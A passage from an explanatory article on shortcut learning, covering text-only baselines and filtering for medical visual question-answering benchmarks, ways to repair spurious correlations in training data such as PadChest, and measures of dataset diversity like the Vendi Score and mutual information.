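| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.0 | 46.7 | 33% |
| M3D-VQA | 25.0 | 52.0 | 36% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 26.0 | 55.1 | 39% |
| 3D-RAD | 45.1 | 68.6 | 43% |
| NeuroQA | 39.5 | 44.6 | 8% |

NeuroQA has by far the lowest figure, but the comparison favours it because its repair directly targeted one of the two baselines. Neither baseline involves training a model on the wording of NeuroQA's 40,355 training questions, some of which give the person's age, which is related to many diagnoses. The small text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions was trained on that benchmark's training set, and training a similar model on NeuroQA might reveal more clues.

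Removing clues from the text also does not guarantee that the scans contain the answers. On the public test questions, choosing the most common answer for each template was right 49.4% of the time. The best vision-language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 47.5% with the scans, and a network trained on the scans scored 43.7%. Two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, not counting the open-ended ones. They gave the same answer to 56 of the 100, and only 27 of those answers matched the official ones.

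Abbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to labels that come from measuring software or clinical examinations, which a person cannot reproduce by looking at a scan. The clinicians did somewhat better on questions that should be answerable by eye, but still averaged only 50.0%. The 49.4% baseline may also be partly luck. If the researchers found the most common answers by counting them in the test questions themselves, always giving the most common answer to a template with 22 yes-or-no questions would score 58% on average, even if the correct answers were random. Either way, a good benchmark of this kind needs a low score without images, but a low score alone does not make a benchmark good.

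### Filtering questions with the models under test

Asadi and colleagues propose a different repair, B-Clean, which tests every model in a comparison on the questions without their images, then removes any question that at least one model got right. They applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, and it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

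The method is simple and works on any existing benchmark, whatever the source of the clue. But it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of a benchmark with no clues, and ten models would eliminate 89%. The cleaned benchmark therefore depends on which models were used to filter it and how many. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the new scores are useful only for comparing those models.

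The remaining questions can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a patient's history points to the right diagnosis in 75 of 100 questions. A filter that removes those 75 leaves only patients whose history is misleading. A model that combines the history with the image may do worse on the remaining 25 than one that ignores the history, even though it would do better on ordinary patients.

The results on MicroVQA are consistent with this problem. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the 240 remaining questions, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro were only slightly above chance, at 22.1% and 23.2%.

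The filter also reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on the other two benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that clues in the text had inflated the original rankings. However, the two models were only 2.0 points apart on the 514 remaining questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 1.1 points on the 428 in MMMU-Pro, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Balancing the answers, as in NeuroQA, avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on any model's mistakes, but it can only remove clues that somebody has identified.

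### Four ways to repair training data

The most direct way to repair the training data is to collect examples of the missing combinations. In PadChest, about 240 more positive images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner would make the condition equally common on both scanners. At the present rate, finding them would take roughly 290,000 more X-rays. Searching medical records would take less work, but if the extra patients came from another hospital or period, they could introduce a new cue. Still, of these remedies, only collecting real examples provides new evidence of how the condition looks on the Imaging Dynamics scanner.

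Reweighting needs no new images. Counting each of the 36 positive Imaging Dynamics images about 7.6 times would equalise the two rates, but a large network could memorise those 36. Subsampling would equalise the rates by discarding about 37,700 (87%) of the negative Imaging Dynamics images. Both methods require a scanner label for every image.

Published results don't reliably show which reweighting method to use, because benchmarks rank the methods differently. Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than others, different remedies should get different scores, and remedies should rank similarly on benchmarks with similar problems. ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, failed all three. Its groups differed so little in accuracy that none was clearly the worst. MultiNLI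 failed only the third test, which is less surprising because its creators designed it for a different purpose.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K, their measure of how much balancing helps, and using the remedy that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They compared this with choosing the remedy with the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones. Their approach equalled or beat both alternatives on five of eight datasets, but never beat the better one by more than 1.1 points. On MetaShift it led to a remedy that scored 72.3%, while the remedy with the best average over the valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. The recommendation is reasonable, but trying several remedies on the actual data is safer.

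Editing existing examples can break a correlation without collecting new data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search each training image for the regions whose removal pushes the model towards a wrong class. They replace those regions with blurred or averaged colours, keep the original label and train on both versions. For one CLIP model, they report gains of 5.7 points on ImageNet and 18.0 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions.

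The search takes a lot of computation. If an image has 49 regions and the method removes ten of them one at a time, it has to compare 445 candidates. Nothing in the method identifies which regions people intended the model to use, either. Covering the grass behind a cow encourages the model to use the cow, but the method could instead cover the cow and keep the label, which would teach the model to use the grass. Chen and colleagues therefore reject edits that destroy too much of the object's meaning, though they have to use the model itself to estimate how much is lost.

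Editing text has similar limits. Deleting telltale words takes little effort, but the fake-news articles remained easy to tell apart after 1,000 informative words had been removed.

Image generators can produce many examples, but they tend to produce typical ones. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) divided the real images in each class into two sets. One contains every image that is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image, and the other contains the rest, which tend to be less typical. Generated images consistently resembled the first set more closely. A generator trained on the original cow photographs would therefore probably produce mostly cows on grass, enlarging the dataset without weakening the shortcut.

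Liu and colleagues select generated images by combining a score for similarity to real images with one for distance from the typical ones. They report matching the performance of real data with up to 40% fewer synthetic images than other selection methods needed. Their diversity score does not measure whether a property is linked to the label, so it could favour images of unusual meadows over images of cows on sand. Engineers can instead prompt a generator for the missing combinations, but they must then check that the images show the right animal, since even a small share of mislabelled images can undo much of the benefit.

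### Measuring diversity

Claims that a dataset is diverse are often hard to check. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets and found an explicit justification of the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of them. Several traffic and crowd datasets were described as covering diverse weather, but one used nine weather categories and another used three. Some dataset creators also assumed that a larger dataset must be more diverse.

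Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset creators define the kind of diversity they want, state how they will measure it, and then test whether the finished dataset has it. For nearly half of the datasets, the evidence of diversity was a trained model's accuracy. This is a poor test because accuracy can also rise when a model learns a shortcut.

One general measure is the Vendi Score. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of examples, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing this table by the number of examples, *n*, gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is:

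Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score can be read as the effective number of different examples. It is 1 if all the examples are identical and *n* if they are all completely different. If they form ten equally common kinds, identical within each kind and completely different between kinds, the score is 10.

The score depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Sourget and colleagues calculated it from samples of PadChest's training images and got 3.0 when they compared pixel values, 5.2 when they compared features from a pretrained network, and 28.5 when they compared edge directions.

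A more basic problem is that the score ignores the labels. A dataset might have cows in five kinds of meadow and camels in five kinds of desert. If all ten combinations are equally common and completely different from one another, the Vendi Score is 10, even though a classifier could get every label right from the background alone. A dataset with equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand would score only 4, but its backgrounds would be no help in predicting the label.

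Mutual information measures that link. For a label *y* and a cue *a*, it is:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(*y*, *a*) × log₂[P(*y*, *a*) / (P(*y*) P(*a*))]

With two equally common labels, the mutual information between cue and label ranges from 0 bits, when the two are independent, to 1 bit, when the cue completely reveals the label. It is 0.71 bits for the original cow and camel photographs, where the background matches the label 95% of the time. Replacing half of those photographs with zoo photographs lowers it to 0.15 bits. Someone has to name and label the cue before the calculation can be done, and Bell and colleagues point out that the result does not measure how easily a model can use the cue. For example, a network that receives only grey images cannot use a link between colour and label, however strong that link is.

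Sourget and colleagues also compared measures of diversity with the performance of networks trained on different parts of PadChest.

| Training images | Positive images | Vendi Score (network features) | AUC on the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 306 | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Men only | 196 | 5.07 | 0.813 |
| Women only | 110 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner only | 270 | 6.07 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 36 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

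The Philips images had the highest Vendi Score, but training on them gave the second-lowest AUC. None of the measures based only on the training images or the patients' details had a rank correlation with AUC above 0.4. But with five training sets, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant.

A network can also raise its AUC in this table by recognising the scanner. On Philips images alone, the network trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.636 and the one trained only on Philips images had 0.607, a much smaller gap than in the table. A measure of diversity that predicted the overall AUC well might therefore just reflect the shortcut.

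An expert can help decide which kind of variety matters. The researchers interviewed one radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest X-rays and considered disease severity less important. A clinician cannot say for certain which cues a network will use, but the scanner did prove to be the most troublesome property in this dataset.

### Why data work is neglected

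Most of these checks are easier than designing a new model, but they earn less recognition. Zhao and colleagues link the gaps in documentation to a research culture that values work on models above work on data. They cite an interview study by Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), which introduced the term "data cascades" for early data problems that build up and cause failures later in a project. Only 40 of the 135 papers that Zhao and colleagues reviewed presented a dataset as the main contribution. The others also introduced a model, task or algorithm, which left less room to describe the data collection.

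Documentation takes time, and it often benefits later users instead of the people who write it. Some venues now publish such work, including a datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An audit can still be unwelcome, because removing a shortcut from a benchmark usually lowers the scores that made a model look successful.

### Cues that nobody thought to test

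The checks in the procedure mostly depend on someone naming a source, a part of the input, a group or a property. Independent data can reveal an unexpected failure, unless the new examples contain the same cue, but people still have to work out what caused it.

Bolaños and colleagues tried to automate some of this search. Their method finds the moments in each clip that most affect a classifier's answer, and six audio-language models describe them. Another language model then looks for descriptions that recur within a class. The method identified laughter and speech as the cues for three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind, it returned only "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the clips to identify the cue.

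It also reported a "beep" in the applause clips that the researchers had not planned to study. Half of the 30 clips they examined contained music, and they think the beep came from cutting the music off abruptly. They did not test whether the classifier relied on the beep. Because the method picks out important moments, it may miss a cue that lasts the whole recording, such as the faint hiss of a particular microphone.
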